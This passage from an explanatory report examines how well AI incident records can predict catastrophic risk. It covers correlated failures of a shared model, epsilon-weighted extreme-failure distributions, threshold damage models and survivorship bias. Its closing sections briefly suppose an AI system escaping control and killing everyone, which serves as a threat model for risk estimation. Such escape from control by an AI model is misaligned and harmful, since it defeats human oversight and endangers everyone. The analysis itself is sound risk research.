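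Analysts could check whether autonomy changes how often incidents are severe by comparing systems that only give advice with systems that act on their own. They would need to match the systems by task and amount of use, since people might give autonomous systems safer or riskier work. Extrapolation would look more reasonable if severe incidents made up the same share of incidents in both groups, but a record dominated by chatbots would be a poor guide if that share were higher for autonomous systems.

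### Many users of the same model

Reliance on a few models can make large failures more likely without changing the average number of failures. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that their AI system fails. If the failures are independent, there is about one a year, and a year with ten or more is almost impossible. If all the hospitals use the same model and a flaw makes them all fail together, there may be no failures for centuries and then 1,000 at once. The average is still one a year, but a five-year record has a 99.5% chance of showing no failures.

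Saeri and colleagues note that a single model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. This also makes protection easier, because a developer who fixes the model reduces all three risks at once.

The timing of incidents would provide evidence of shared failure. If the systems of one provider's customers tend to fail on the same day, especially after an update, their risks are linked, as they were for the companies hit by the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024. There is less reason for concern about shared failure if these failures coincide no more often than failures among customers of different providers.

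Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, suggests a way to include such changes when there is too little AI data to fit. The analyst borrows a distribution from a similar technology, such as older warehouse robots, and adds a small probability ε (epsilon) of an extreme failure:

F(x) = (1 − ε) F_old(x) + ε F_extreme(x)

Perrier points out that AI could make a system less likely to go from normal operation to a minor failure but more likely to go straight to a major one. A decline in minor failures would then be a misleading sign of safety.

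The difficulty is choosing ε. If ε is 1 in 10,000, there is an 85% chance that the roughly 1,600 incidents in the AI Incident Database would include no extreme failure. Even if none of them was extreme, the record would rule out only values of ε above about 1 in 530. Experts have to use their judgement to choose a value below that limit and to specify all of F_extreme.

### Thresholds past which damage jumps

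A system can also behave safely until some condition passes a critical point. In *Threshold Crossings*, a short theoretical paper, Perrier (2025) models this with a control parameter, here called c, and a critical value c*. In the model, damage is zero until c passes c*. The system then moves to a different state, and damage grows as (c − c*)^k, where k depends on how the system changes and how much harm each change does.

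Damage exceeds y only when the parameter exceeds c* by a margin proportional to y^(1/k). If the margins follow a power law with a tail exponent of 2, the damage follows one with a tail exponent of 2/k. Damage 1,000 times as large is then a million times rarer if k = 1, but only about 32 times rarer if k = 4. If the margins have a thin tail instead, the damage does not follow a power law.

The result depends on assumptions about c, for which Perrier has no data. The paper does not specify whether c is computing power, autonomy, the intensity of attacks or something else. Its mathematics is also inconsistent, because the main theorem assumes that the margin shrinks towards zero as losses get larger, while the formula in the proof makes the margin grow. If the margin grows, damage starts from zero at c*, so the model no longer produces the sudden jump it was meant to explain.

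Even without this proof, if large losses occur only above c*, a record from below c* contains none of them, however long it is. Researchers could look for a threshold by increasing the number of interacting agents, or the freedom each one has, in a simulated economy or computer network. A sudden rise in damage would support the threshold view, while a smooth rise would count against it only for the range they tested.

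### Incidents that prompt repairs

People respond to accidents, so estimates based on past incidents can be too high. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. Experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues thought that practical, cost-effective measures would reduce the chance of dangerous capabilities causing a catastrophe from about 22% to 12%. They still gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030.

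Repairs tend to address failures that have already happened, which may be why the tail of nuclear accident costs became heavier after Three Mile Island. Fixing a chatbot's advice on self-harm does not necessarily make the same model harder to misuse for a biological weapon.

A useful test would compare the rate of similar failures per use before and after a well-known incident, separately for mild and severe cases. If both rates fell by the same proportion, past rates would overstate future risk at every level of severity. If only the mild failure rate fell, the estimated chance of a catastrophe should hardly change.

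How much repairs help also depends on whether disasters come in all sizes. With a tail exponent of 0.60, disasters with at least 100 deaths are about 55,000 times as common as extinction, so people would almost certainly get many warnings first. If a system that escapes control kills either everyone or no one, there might be no smaller disaster of that kind to prompt repairs before extinction.

### Records that nobody survives to keep

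Incident records cannot include human extinction, because no one would be left to record it. Because of this selection effect, anyone who looks back will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low.

If 1,000 worlds each had a 10% yearly chance of extinction and another 1,000 each had a 0.1% chance, about 42 of the first group and 970 of the second would still have people in them after 30 years. Historians in all of these surviving worlds would find no past extinctions. Yet 96% of the surviving worlds would be the safer kind, so people who didn't know which kind they lived in could treat their survival as evidence of safety. Philosophers disagree about whether they should, because nobody could have observed their own extinction.

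Observer selection has probably had a negligible effect on AI incident records so far. If AI had a 1% chance of causing extinction between late 2022 and now, selection has removed only 1% of possible histories, which hardly changes the count of ordinary incidents. The effect grows with the chance of extinction over the period of the record, so it matters more for a dangerous technology with a long history. It matters little for disasters that leave nearly everyone alive, even those that kill a million people.

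Records of precursors are more vulnerable to survivorship bias. If half of all serious losses of control ended in extinction, survivors would find too few of them in their records and underestimate how often they begin. An independent record could reveal such a gap. For example, craters on the Moon preserve evidence of impacts from a period whose traces have vanished on Earth. AI has no such record, but researchers can run simulations and count the runs that nobody survives. Comparing all the runs with only those that have survivors would show how large the bias is under the simulation's assumptions.
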